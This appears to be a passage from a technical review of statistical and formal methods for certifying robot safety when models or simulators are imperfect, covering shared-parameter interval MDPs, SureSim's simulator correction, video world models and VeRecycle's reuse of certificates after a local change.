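For example, suppose the toy robot slips with probability θ₁ on tiles, θ₂ on carpet and (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 where they meet. Based on the counts, θ₁ and θ₂ each lie between 0.10 and 0.20. The probability at the border must then also lie in this range, even if the robot has never been there. Now suppose the robot has crossed the border often enough to narrow the interval there to 0.14 to 0.16. The sum θ₁ + θ₂ can then be at most 0.32, so θ₁ and θ₂ cannot both be 0.20. The worst-case probability that the robot takes one step on tiles and one on carpet without slipping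 therefore rises from 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70.

The second gain is hard to obtain in a large model, because the adversary has to use the same parameter values everywhere and can no longer solve each step separately. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose new parameter values for each state and action, which brings the example back to 0.64. Their most practical method keeps only the first gain. It uses two linear programs per formula to find the formula's smallest and largest values within the region, and then solves an ordinary interval MDP with these tighter intervals. If the formulas contain products of parameters, the method replaces the products with linear inequalities that enclose them.

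The following results compare this method with pooled counts alone. Both used the same 100,000 trajectories and a 99.9% confidence level. Each range gives lower and upper bounds on the satisfaction probability of the true model's optimal policy.

| Benchmark (states) | Pooled counts | Shared parameters | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding a collision (5,463) | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.719 to 0.767 | 4 s and 6 s |
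| Aircraft avoiding a collision (294,458) | 0.628 to 0.920 | 0.754 to 0.850 | 688 s and 883 s |
| Mars rover (191,868) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 | 92 s and 115 s |
| Mars rover (1,749,083) | 0 to 0.877 | 0.599 to 0.635 | 2,169 s and 2,306 s |

For the rover, pooled counts alone gave no guarantee, while the shared parameters gave a range less than 0.04 wide. A more exact method, in which the adversary chooses from the full region at each state and action, narrowed the range for the larger aircraft model to between 0.769 and 0.838. But it took five times as long and did not finish within two hours on any rover model.

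The region can also be empty. If the intervals for tiles and carpet both end at 0.20 but the interval at the border starts at 0.30, no values of θ₁ and θ₂ fit the data. At 99.9% confidence, this happens with probability at most 0.001 if the model is correct, so an empty region is strong evidence that the formulas are wrong, perhaps because there is a puddle at the border. Separate intervals would not have revealed this. When the region is empty, Schnitzer and colleagues recommend returning to the original intervals, because they don't depend on the formulas. A nonempty region doesn't confirm the model, because a wrong formula can still fit the data when the intervals are wide.

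### Conditions on the states and the counts

All these methods need a finite list of states that the engineer can recognize in the data. A robot's position is continuous, so she has to divide the floor into cells. This can break the Markov property, since a robot that has just entered a cell from the left is more likely to be near the cell's left edge. The racing car is harder because its network reads 21 distances. A grid with only ten values for each distance would have 10²¹ cells.

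The robot must also visit the states that matter, including dangerous ones. Meggendorfer and colleagues assume that the engineer may collect samples from any state, even an unsafe one. To learn how often a real robot slips beside the forbidden zone, the engineer has to run it there and let it slip.

The guarantee assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same between counting and deployment. Robust value iteration lets the adversary choose new probabilities at every step, so the bound also covers changes within the intervals. But the intervals are only wide enough to cover sampling error, and they narrow with more data, so they cover smaller changes. A worn tyre can move the true probability outside its interval. An engineer who expects such wear has to keep learning the intervals while the robot is in use.

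Finally, the counts have to come from the real system. In Schnitzer and colleagues' experiments, PRISM, a tool for analysing probabilistic models, generated all the trajectories. The certified 0.710 therefore applies to the drone model in PRISM, with drift parameters from a distribution the experimenters chose.

Estimating the unknown probabilities from real runs can be practical if they depend on only a few parameters. Fifteen runs of the toy robot contain 3,000 steps. If it slips on 500 of them and the slip probability is the same everywhere, the 99% interval for this probability is about 0.149 to 0.185. The coupling bound would be useless here, because a mismatch of 0.018 per step over 200 steps leaves less than 3% of the guarantee. Robust value iteration instead calculates the policy's guarantee for the worst slip probability in the interval, at which the robot slips about 37 times per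 run instead of 33. If the policy recovers well from slips, the guarantee may fall only slightly below 0.997. It would still not cover brake failure unless the engineer added the failure to the model and estimated its probability as well. If no brake failed in the 3,000 steps, the 99% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the failure probability would be 0.0015 per step, so as many as 26% of runs could still end in a brake failure.

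## Correcting a simulator's success rate with paired real trials

An engineer who needs only a robot's overall success rate can correct her simulator's estimate without finding out why the simulator is wrong. She runs the robot in a small sample of environments, simulates the same environments, and uses the average difference to correct the success rate from a much larger set of simulated runs. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of this method called SureSim. In experiments with a robot arm, SureSim saved more than a fifth of the hardware trials in two of three cases and none in the third.

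### The corrected average

SureSim applies prediction-powered inference, a statistical method for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap predictions. The engineer draws n + N environments at random from those in which the robot will work. She simulates the policy in all of them and runs the real robot in n of them, which she also picks at random. Write Yᵢ for the real score in environment i and fᵢ for the simulated score, both between 0 and 1. The estimate of the average real score is

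μ̂ = (1/(n + N)) Σ fᵢ over all environments + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) over the paired environments.

The expected value of this sum is E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y], so the simulated scores cancel on average, however poor the simulator is. If the simulator reports success every time, the estimate is the average of the real scores. If it reports success or failure by coin toss, the estimate is still right on average but noisier. If the engineer tunes the simulator on the outcomes of the paired trials, this result may no longer hold, because f then depends on the data used to correct it.

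For the confidence interval, Badithela and colleagues use a method by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which is valid for any number of trials and any distribution of scores between known limits. In this method, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new score will be above or below a candidate mean m. If m is the true mean, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money grows tenfold with probability at most one in ten. The method rejects every m at which the money grows tenfold, and the remaining values form a 90% interval. The gambler bets more when the scores vary little, which makes the interval narrower.

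### Kitchen objects on a Franka arm

Badithela and colleagues collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. For the extra simulations, they took more than 2,100 object models from an existing collection. They tested two policies on a Franka arm. One was a diffusion policy that they had trained only to put a tomato on a plate. This type of policy generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

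A real run scored 0 if the arm did not grasp the object, 1 if it completed the task, and 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for stages in between. To make the simulated scores more predictive, Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed in the real and simulated runs. For each real starting position, they also averaged the scores of 20 simulated runs that started from slightly different positions. The following figures are averages over 100 random draws of 60 pairs.

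| | Diffusion policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, three starting positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra simulations | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Correlation of real and simulated scores | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Average real score | 0.246 | 0.825 | 0.983 |
| Average simulated score, paired objects | 0.188 | 0.820 | 0.932 |
| Average simulated score, extra objects | 0.174 | 0.772 | 0.928 |
| Variance of the real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
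| Variance of the differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Hardware trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

For the diffusion policy, the average over all 760 simulated scores is 0.175 and the correction is 0.246 − 0.188 = 0.058, so the estimate is 0.233. The 90% interval was 0.160 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. Since the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, real trials alone would need about 82 to match 60 pairs. Each trial of the diffusion policy consisted of five runs with the same object, so the 60 pairs took 300 runs of the arm. (The appendix gives the correlation as 0.702.)

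### When the simulator helps

The variance of the estimate is a weighted average of two variances:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) [ n/(n + N) · Var(Y) + N/(n + N) · Var(Y − f) ].

Without extra simulations, only Var(Y) counts, as in ordinary real testing. As N grows, the weight moves to Var(Y − f), so simulation helps only if the differences vary less than the real scores. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, gives the same condition for large N. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and ρ is their correlation, then

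Var(Y − f) = σ_Y² + σ_f² − 2ρσ_Yσ_f.

The variance of the difference between real and simulated scores is less than the variance of the real scores, σ_Y², when their correlation ρ exceeds σ_f/(2σ_Y). If the two variances are equal, this threshold is one half. Below the threshold, subtracting the simulated score adds more noise than it removes. Averaging many simulated runs reduces σ_f and so lowers the threshold, which was about 0.3 for π0 with four starting positions.

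The formula also shows why the interval stops shrinking. Even with unlimited simulations, the variance cannot fall below Var(Y − f)/n, because the engineer has only n pairs from which to estimate the correction. For the diffusion policy, the standard error is 0.042 with 60 real trials alone, 0.035 with 100 extra simulations and 0.031 with 700, and it cannot fall below 0.030. Badithela and colleagues confirmed this limit for π0 by reusing their object models to reach 50,000 extra simulations. SureSim's interval had reached its final width by 5,000. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of bias correction in general, that the estimate of real performance does not improve in proportion to the number of simulations.

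The two π0 experiments differ only in the fourth starting position. If the four positions were equally frequent, the published averages imply scores of about 0.35 in reality and 0.48 in simulation at the fourth position, and 0.98 and 0.93 at the others. The difference between the fourth position and the others accounts for nearly all of the 0.59 correlation. At the three easy positions, almost every real run succeeded, and the simulator did not predict the few failures.

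An engineer could use the same contrast without a simulator by running 15 real trials at each position instead of drawing the positions at random. The variance within positions is about 0.063, compared with 0.138 for all real scores and 0.090 for the differences between real and simulated scores, so this design would have reduced the variance more than unlimited simulation did.

### Estimating how much weight the simulator deserves

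SureSim subtracts the full simulated score. The method of control variates multiplies it by a factor β first, so that a weakly correlated simulator has little influence. With the best β, the variance becomes

(1/n) (1 − ρ² N/(n + N)) Var(Y),

and any correlation other than zero should help. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, applied this method to self-driving cars, using recorded drives and a simulator that reconstructs them. The real and simulated distances to the nearest vehicle had a correlation above 0.9. At intersections, 138 pairs and 781 extra simulations gave as precise an average as 807 real drives would have.

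The simulator was a poor predictor for Luo and colleagues' second robot, a four-legged walker. The correlation between its real and simulated speed errors was 0.073, and the method reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then used some of the 200 pairs to train a network that predicts the real error from the simulated error and the commanded velocity. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left fewer pairs for the estimate, and the best version reduced the variance by 6%. They state that a reduction of this size would otherwise take 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more would be enough.

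The formula also assumes that the engineer knows the best β, but she has to estimate it from the pairs. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of this estimation on a tuned form of prediction-powered inference that works in the same way. For normally distributed scores and unlimited simulations, tuning helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.13 for 60 pairs and 0.071 for 200, so the walker's correlation was barely above it. If the engineer estimates β and the average from the same pairs, the usual variance formula also understates the variance, and the intervals can be too narrow. Using each half of the pairs to set β for the other half removes the bias but raises the threshold.

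Badithela and colleagues tested the coverage of control variates by treating one simulator setting as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. With 100 pairs and a correlation of 0.97, coverage fell as they added simulations. They could only estimate the true average from 400 further runs, but coverage also fell, to below the nominal level, on artificial data with a known average. SureSim's intervals kept their coverage in those tests.

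Rare disagreements are one possible cause in the lighting test. The differences had a variance of 0.006, which would result if the two settings disagreed by half a point in 2.4% of pairs. About 9% of samples of 100 pairs would then contain no disagreements, and the variance estimated from those samples would omit this source of error.

Control variates also become inefficient at high confidence if the engineer uses Chebyshev's inequality, as in the version Badithela and colleagues tested. The interval extends about 3.2 standard errors to each side at 90% confidence, but 100 at 99.99%. However, the method does not need scores with known limits. *X4Val* (2026) extends control variates to data without direct pairs, for example when the real and simulated runs come from different scenarios. It trains a network on the available data and uses the network's predictions as the control variate.

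### Temporal properties and rare failures

To use SureSim for a temporal property φ, the engineer scores each real run 1 if it satisfies φ and 0 otherwise. The average real score is then the probability of satisfying φ, and the lower end of the interval is a certified lower bound on that probability. The partial scores in the Franka experiments can't be read this way, since an average of 0.5 could mean that the arm always grasps the object but never delivers it. The simulated score can still be any number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of 20 simulated runs that satisfy φ.

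Suppose that the simulated score is also 0 or 1, that the real and simulated satisfaction probabilities are p and q, and that the verdicts differ in a fraction d of the pairs. Then

Var(Y − f) = d − (p − q)².

If p and q are equal, simulation helps only when d is less than p(1 − p). For a robot that succeeds half the time, this means the verdicts must differ in fewer than 25% of pairs, and for one that succeeds 99% of the time, in fewer than 0.99%. The method is therefore most useful for robots that fail fairly often. If p and q are both 0.8 and the verdicts differ in 5% of pairs, 100 pairs with unlimited simulations estimate the real success rate as precisely as 320 real runs alone.

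The correction accounts for events missing from the simulator, even if no one has identified them. If the toy robot's brake fails in 18% of runs, about 11 of 60 real runs will include a brake failure. But a simulator that never produces a failure cannot be used to predict which runs will fail. The model of the F1/10 car gave the ten verified controllers a score of 1 in every run, so the corrected estimate for the shiny corridor would just be the real average, 0.64.

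Ruling out rare failures still takes many real runs, because a few dozen can easily miss them. Suppose the toy robot completes 15 paired runs, all successful both in reality and in simulation. The real satisfaction probability is at least the simulated one minus the probability that a run succeeds in simulation but fails in reality. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the probability of such a disagreement is 0.181, so the guarantee is 0.997 − 0.181 = 0.816, slightly below the 0.819 that the 15 real runs give alone. Showing that these disagreements occur in fewer than one run in a thousand takes about 3,000 pairs without one, which is as many real runs as direct testing needs for the same bound on failures.

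### Which environments the trials represent

The guarantee holds for the distribution of environments the engineer samples from. If she tests a kitchen robot only on objects she owns, the interval is valid for those objects. Luo and colleagues note that data collectors often favour interesting or safety-critical situations, which also breaks the assumption of random sampling.

Badithela and colleagues had no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models to sample from, so they assumed that their 120 objects represent kitchen objects in general. They also removed models from the larger collection whose category or shape had no counterpart among the 120. The remaining models may still have been harder for π0 than the 120 objects. With four starting positions, π0's average simulated score was 0.820 on the 120 objects and 0.772 on the remaining models, a larger difference than chance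 would usually produce with 120 objects.

This difference carries over into the estimate, because the simulated scores cancel only if both sets of objects come from the same distribution. The corrected average for π0 is about 0.778, while the real trials average 0.825. If the robot will handle objects like those in the set of 120, SureSim's estimate is too low by 0.047. If it will handle objects like those in the set of 2,100, the average from the real trials is probably too high, but the correction may also be wrong because it comes entirely from the set of 120.

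An engineer can also choose real trials deliberately. Badithela and colleagues suggest, as future work, choosing them where the simulator is least accurate. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) selects camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions for a budget of 100 real trials. To keep SureSim's estimate unbiased, the engineer would have to choose trials at random with known probabilities and give more weight to those that were less likely to be chosen.

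### Video models in place of a simulator

Building a physics simulation of every object and room takes a lot of work. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) also uses prediction-powered inference, but creates its simulated scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, a technique that reconstructs a scene from photographs. A learned video model replaces both the reconstructed scene and the physics. It generates the camera images that should follow from the robot's actions, and the policy chooses its next actions based on those images.

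In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team compared such a model's predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials of a two-armed robot. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. Each video lasted only eight seconds, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere while the gripper handled something else. The videos still helped the team find dangerous behaviour. In one, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and the team reproduced this with real props.

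Researchers usually judge these models by comparing average success rates across policies, according to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), the predicted and real success rates of six policies had a correlation of 0.983. But SureSim needs a correlation across paired trials of a single policy, which a high correlation between averages does not imply. The scene-generation system *SimFoundry* (2026) provides an example, although it uses a conventional simulator. On a dish-stacking task, three policies succeeded in 100%, 100% and 40% of real trials and in 34%, 64% and 0% of simulated ones, a correlation of 0.88. But the first policy always succeeded in real trials, so its results have no variance for the simulator to explain. Subtracting its simulated score, which is 1 in 34% of trials and 0 in the rest, would add a variance of 0.22.

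The gap between real and generated success rates also varies widely between video models. *Inertial Video World Models* (2026) reports average gaps of 15 to 42 percentage points for five models, and describes this comparison as calibration at the level of policies, not agreement between paired trajectories. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models ranked two policies in the wrong order when they generated images with only two sampling steps. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error in the generated video.

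Models are particularly weak at simulating failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that earlier models often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, but this error was measured against a physics simulator, not real trials. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies the same problem, which it calls "failure insensitivity".

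Paired real trials could correct the resulting bias, since prediction-powered inference works with any predictor. They would also correct an automatic judge's mistakes in scoring the videos, if the engineer scores the real runs reliably and uses the same judge for the paired and extra videos. But if the video model turns most failures into successes, its scores will barely correlate with the real ones, and the extra videos will do little to reduce the number of real trials needed. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found that video models overestimate success on some tasks and underestimate it on others, but it leaves certified uncertainty to future work.

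## Keeping part of a guarantee after some rooms have changed

An engineer may know where the real world differs from the model but not how. For example, someone may have spilled water in one room of a warehouse, and nobody has measured how slippery the floor is. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much of a robot's old guarantee remains, however the water affects the robot's movement. It needs no new simulations, training or real trials, because the certificate for the dry warehouse already bounds how often the robot enters that room.

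### A certificate that falls on average

The robot has to reach a target without first entering an unsafe set, such as the walls. The certificate is a function C that gives every state a non-negative number. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced it as a "reach-avoid supermartingale". To guarantee success with probability ρ, it must meet three conditions:

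1. C is at most 1 at every permitted starting state.
2. C is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
3. At every state outside the target where C is below 1/(1 − ρ), the expected value of C after the next step is lower than its current value by at least a fixed amount ε > 0.

For ρ = 0.99, C must be at least 100 on the walls. C decreases on average at each step, though a random slip can still raise it.

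We derive the guarantee by stopping each run when it reaches the target or when C reaches 100, whichever happens first. Until then, C falls by at least ε per step on average. Since C starts at 1 or less and cannot go below 0, runs stop within 1/ε steps on average, so each run eventually stops with probability 1.

Ville's inequality bounds the probability that a run stops at 100. It applies to any non-negative supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its current value. If such a quantity starts at M₀, then

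P(it ever reaches K) ≤ M₀/K.

This is because the expected value when a run stops is at most M₀. If a fraction q of runs stop at K or above, they contribute at least qK to this expected value, so q is at most M₀/K. Here M₀ is at most 1 and K is 100, so at most 1% of runs stop at 100 or above. The rest reach the target without touching a wall, since C is at least 100 at the walls.

Unlike the bound from 1,000 simulated runs, this guarantee has no sampling error or deadline, and it covers every permitted starting state. But it requires knowing the model's equations and finding C. Lutz and colleagues represent C with a neural network and find it using the method from *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024). The method trains the network to satisfy the three conditions at sampled states, then divides the floor into cells and tries to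 prove the conditions for every state in each cell. Cells that violate a condition supply new training examples.

### Counting the changed room as a failure

If the dynamics have changed in one room, where the lowest value of C is 5, we can stop each run when C reaches 5 instead of 100. Before that, the robot cannot have been in the changed room, so it has moved according to the old dynamics and C has fallen on average as before. By Ville's inequality, at most 1/5 of runs reach 5. The others, at least 80% of runs, reach the target without entering the changed room or touching a wall.

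If m is the lowest value of C in the changed region, the remaining guarantee is

min(ρ, 1 − 1/m).

The remaining guarantee is 0.5 for m = 2, 0.95 for m = 20, and the full 0.99 for m of 100 or more. No guarantee remains if m is 1 or less. The calculation treats every entry into the room as a failure, so the result is the same whether the water makes the robot slide, stops it or has no effect.

The coupling argument from the toy robot gives almost the same guarantee as the formula. The robot behaves the same in the old and new warehouses until it enters the changed room, which happens with probability at most 0.2, so the guarantee falls to 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79. The formula gives 0.8 because it uses Ville's inequality once to cover both walls and water.

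Lutz and colleagues prove that their formula gives the highest threshold that C can certify for every possible change in the region. Their proof uses a robot that gets stuck at the state with the lowest value of C, where C can no longer fall. They overlook the case where this state is inside the target. A robot that has reached the target has already succeeded, so the engineer can ignore target states when finding the minimum. The published formula is still safe in this case, but it may lead her to discard a guarantee that she could have kept.

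The formula's lower bound on the success probability can also be improved. If C is at most 0.5 at every start, Ville's inequality limits the failure probability in the example to 0.5/5, so a guarantee of 0.9 remains. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) improves the bound in another way, using the time a run needs to climb to a high value. While C is below 5, an average fall of at least ε per step means that its expected next value is at most γ = 1 − ε/5 times its current value. If a run needs at least N steps to climb to 5, the failure probability is at most γ^N/5. With ε = 0.01 and N = 50, this raises the remaining guarantee from 0.8 to 0.819.

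Finding the exact minimum of C can be slow for a neural network, so *VeRecycle* uses interval bound propagation, which computes bounds that contain every output the network can produce for a range of inputs. If these bounds place the minimum between 4 and 5.5, the program reports 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. Dividing the room into smaller pieces could raise this to at most 0.82, so an engineer who needs 0.85 would have to change the certificate or learn more about the spill.

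### Sixty-three changes in nine rooms

The test environment is a simulated square floor with nine rooms in three rows, numbered 0 to 8. Each room is one unit wide, and the robot moves up to 0.1 units along each axis per step, plus a small random disturbance. Žikelić and colleagues introduced this environment in 2023 and found that they had to break the journey from room 0 to room 8 into shorter subtasks.

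Lutz and colleagues used nine subtasks, such as going from the centre of room 4 to the centre of room 5. For each one they trained a neural policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and searched for the highest ρ they could certify. They then changed the dynamics in each of seven rooms, one room at a time, which gave 63 combinations of subtask and change.

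They compared *VeRecycle* with three ways of repeating the verification. All three count the changed room as unsafe and assume that a robot entering it gets stuck. The first only checks that the old certificate proves the threshold *VeRecycle* found. The second uses the old certificate as a starting point for further training, and the third trains a new one from scratch. The table gives averages over the 63 combinations and five random seeds.

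| Method | Time | Remaining guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| *VeRecycle* | 0.33 s | 0.59 |
| Check *VeRecycle*'s threshold | 9.2 s | 0.59 |
| Retrain from the old certificate | 192 s | 0.62 |
| Train a new certificate | 919 s | 0.51 |

*VeRecycle* was about 2,800 times as fast as training from scratch. It was 28 times as fast as the check, although Lutz and colleagues describe this advantage as two orders of magnitude. The result for new certificates was low because they are difficult to train. Any old certificate that *VeRecycle* accepts also solves the problem given to the third method, so a perfect search for a new certificate would never do worse than *VeRecycle*.

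The average of 0.59 includes many cases in which no method could keep any of the guarantee. If the seven changed rooms were all the rooms except the first and last, 14 of the 63 combinations changed the room where the subtask starts or ends, and a robot that might get stuck there has no guarantee. The average over the other 49 combinations would be about 0.76.

Some of the remaining loss comes from the certificates. For two of the nine subtasks, Lutz and colleagues had "tight" certificates, in which C is below 1/(1 − ρ) only in the rooms where the subtask starts and ends, so a change in any other room causes no loss. The other seven certificates were "loose", with lower values elsewhere, even in rooms the robot may hardly ever visit. Training did not push these values higher as long as C met its three conditions.

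### A new route around the spill

To get from room 0 to room 8, the robot runs several policies in sequence. Each policy ends in a region where the next may start, so the guarantee for the whole route is the product of the individual guarantees. In the illustrated example, the water is in room 2 and the guarantees change as follows.

| Subtask | Before the spill | After the spill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
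| 1 → 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 2 → 5 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 5 → 8 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 4 → 5 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 0 → 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 3 → 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 4 → 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 7 → 8 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

The original route through rooms 1, 2 and 5 had a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.81 = 0.53 and now has none. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best replacement, through rooms 3, 4 and 7, with a guarantee of 0.34. The robot can use this route immediately because the policies and certificates for its subtasks already exist.

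The route through rooms 3, 4 and 5 also had a guarantee of 0.53 before the spill and doesn't pass through room 2, but its guarantee falls to 0.20 because two of its certificates are loose in that room. With tight certificates, it would have stayed at 0.53. Similarly, the first subtask's guarantee drops from 0.88 to 0.25 because C is only about 1.33 somewhere in room 2. The drop doesn't mean that the robot often strays into room 2 on its way to room 1.

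Over all seven changes, *VeRecycle* kept an average guarantee of 0.38 for the whole journey, compared with 0.42 for retraining from the old certificates and 0.20 for training new ones. For changes in rooms 5 and 7, next to the goal, *VeRecycle* averaged 0.24 and retraining averaged 0.40. For the other five rooms, *VeRecycle* did slightly better, with 0.44 against 0.42. If room 5 changes, for example, the robot has to finish with the subtask from room 7 to room 8, whose certificate is loose and also has low values in room 5.

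Based on the average time per subtask, *VeRecycle* would take about 3 seconds to update all nine subtasks one after another, while retraining from the old certificates would take about half an hour. A robot could therefore take the safest known route immediately while a computer looks for better certificates.

### Recounting stored simulations

An engineer who has saved her simulated trajectories can apply the same idea without a certificate. Suppose all 1,000 of the toy robot's runs satisfied φ, but three crossed a corner that is now wet. She counts these three as failures, and the Clopper-Pearson lower bound falls from 0.997 to 0.992. If 200 runs had crossed the corner, the bound would be about 0.78.

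This recount works for any temporal property, and a loose certificate does not affect it. For the robot going from room 0 to room 1, it would directly measure how often the policy enters room 2. But the resulting bound has the same limits as any other bound from simulated runs. The engineer also has to draw the boundary of the changed region without looking at the runs. If she shrinks the wet area until it just misses the recorded paths, the bound is no longer valid.

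### Changes that stay inside the boundary

Both calculations require the engineer to know a region that contains the whole change. That is plausible for a spill, but not for a brake that may fail anywhere, because the changed region is then the whole floor. In the F1/10 corridor, the region would include every position from which a shiny panel deflects a laser ray. The car has to pass through that region to take the turn, so no guarantee would remain.

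A new object can also affect the robot from a distance. Lutz and colleagues' policies take the robot's exact position as input, but a robot whose policy uses a camera or LiDAR may detect a new shelf in room 2 through an open door and turn differently in room 1. The changed region must then include every state in which the policy's input has changed, and these states may span several rooms.

Outside the region, the old model has to be accurate enough that C still falls on average. We can cap C at 100 without breaking the proof. If the distribution of the robot's next state is off by a total variation distance of η, the expected value of C is then off by at most 100η. If 100η is less than ε, C still falls on average and the whole guarantee holds over any number of steps, whereas the coupling bound weakens at every step.

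The slack is small, however. A robot that needs 80 steps on average can have an ε of at most 1/80, because C starts at 1 or less, so it tolerates an η of at most 0.000125. A brake that fails with probability 0.001 per step and sends the robot into a wall could exceed the slack many times over. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) instead adds an explicit margin when it transfers a certificate from a simple model to a more complex system. The margin must outweigh the remaining mismatch between the two.

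### Repairing the certificate around a new obstacle

*VeRecycle* leaves the policy and certificate unchanged, and the guaranteed probability is lower. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to restore the whole guarantee for deterministic systems by changing the policy and certificate near a new obstacle. The certificate is a function B that is at most 0 at the start and positive on unsafe states. A step from a state where B is at most 0 always leads to another such state, so the robot never becomes unsafe, though B does not show that it reaches its goal.

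The program draws a box around the obstacle and keeps the old policy and certificate outside it. Inside the box, it first changes only the last layer of the certificate's neural network. With the other layers fixed, the conditions are linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can solve for them on a grid of states. An added margin covers the states between grid points. If no solution exists, the program adjusts the policy as well, and if that fails, it retrains both inside the box. Finally, it checks that the old and new certificates fit together where the robot enters and leaves the box.

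| Benchmark | Repair, first obstacle | Full retraining, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 68 s | 1,516 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 50 s | 1,310 s | 54 s |
| Mountain Car | 322 s | 1,114 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | 932 s | failed | 83 s |

Full retraining also failed for the second obstacle on all four benchmarks within the two-hour limit. The published average speed-up of 17.3 covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, with speed-ups ranging from 3.5 to 26. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original ones.

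The size of the box also affects repair. On Mountain Car and Pendulum, the quick repairs failed when the box margin was 0.6 times the default, and local retraining became necessary when it was 1.4 times the default.

The repair needs the obstacle's position and the equations of motion around it, so it could route a robot around a new shelf but could not certify driving through a puddle of unknown slipperiness. An engineer could treat the puddle as an obstacle if there is room to drive around it. *VeRecycle* and the repair method both start after someone has noticed a change and marked its location. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that helps with noticing changes by testing during a run whether C still falls as the old model predicts.

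## Certifying again when the policy or the environment keeps changing

Often the environment changes without anyone noticing, or engineers retrain the policy every few weeks. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) studied unannounced changes in the environment in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*. They swapped the transition probabilities of a simulated system while an algorithm was still learning them.

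Suilen and colleagues' main test is a chain of 30 states. One action moves the agent to the next state with probability 0.95 and back to the start with probability 0.05. A second action reverses these probabilities, and a third makes both outcomes equally likely. With the first action, the agent needs about 69 steps on average to reach the last state. After between 100 and 100,000 trajectories, they swapped the probabilities of the first two actions. An agent that kept using the first action would then need more than 10³⁷ steps on average.

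### Intervals that follow new data

The algorithm keeps an interval for each transition probability, as in an interval MDP. It also keeps a "strength", which is roughly the number of past observations that the interval is worth. The strength is itself a range, from n_low to n_high. If an action leads to a particular next state in k of N new attempts, each end P of that state's interval moves to

P′ = (nP + k) / (n + N).

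Each new limit is an average of the old limit and the new frequency, weighted by n and N. The algorithm normally uses n = n_high. It gives old data less weight when new data contradict them, using n_low for the lower limits if any next state's frequency falls below its interval and for the upper limits if any frequency lies above its interval.

Suppose the toy robot's interval for moving straight ahead is 0.75 to 0.90, the interval for each sideways slip is 0.05 to 0.20, and the strength is 50 to 400. If the robot goes straight in 80 of 100 new attempts and slips ten times to each side, the first interval narrows to 0.76 to 0.88. If it instead goes straight only 60 times and slips 20 times to each side, that interval widens to 0.65 to 0.84. It still excludes the new frequency of 0.60, because its lower bound is a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.60. While the interval is adjusting, it tends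 to overstate the robot's chance of moving as intended.

As printed, the rule cannot widen the intervals in the chain, where each action has only two outcomes. If the success rate is below its interval, the failure rate is above its own interval, so the rule uses n_low for both ends and the interval shrinks as it moves.

Without a cap, the strength grows with every observation. If the swap comes after 10,000 attempts at an action, the algorithm needs about 10,000 more to lower its estimate from 0.95 to 0.50. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength. With a cap of 100, one batch of 100 new attempts lowers the estimate by the same amount, however long the agent had been learning before the swap.

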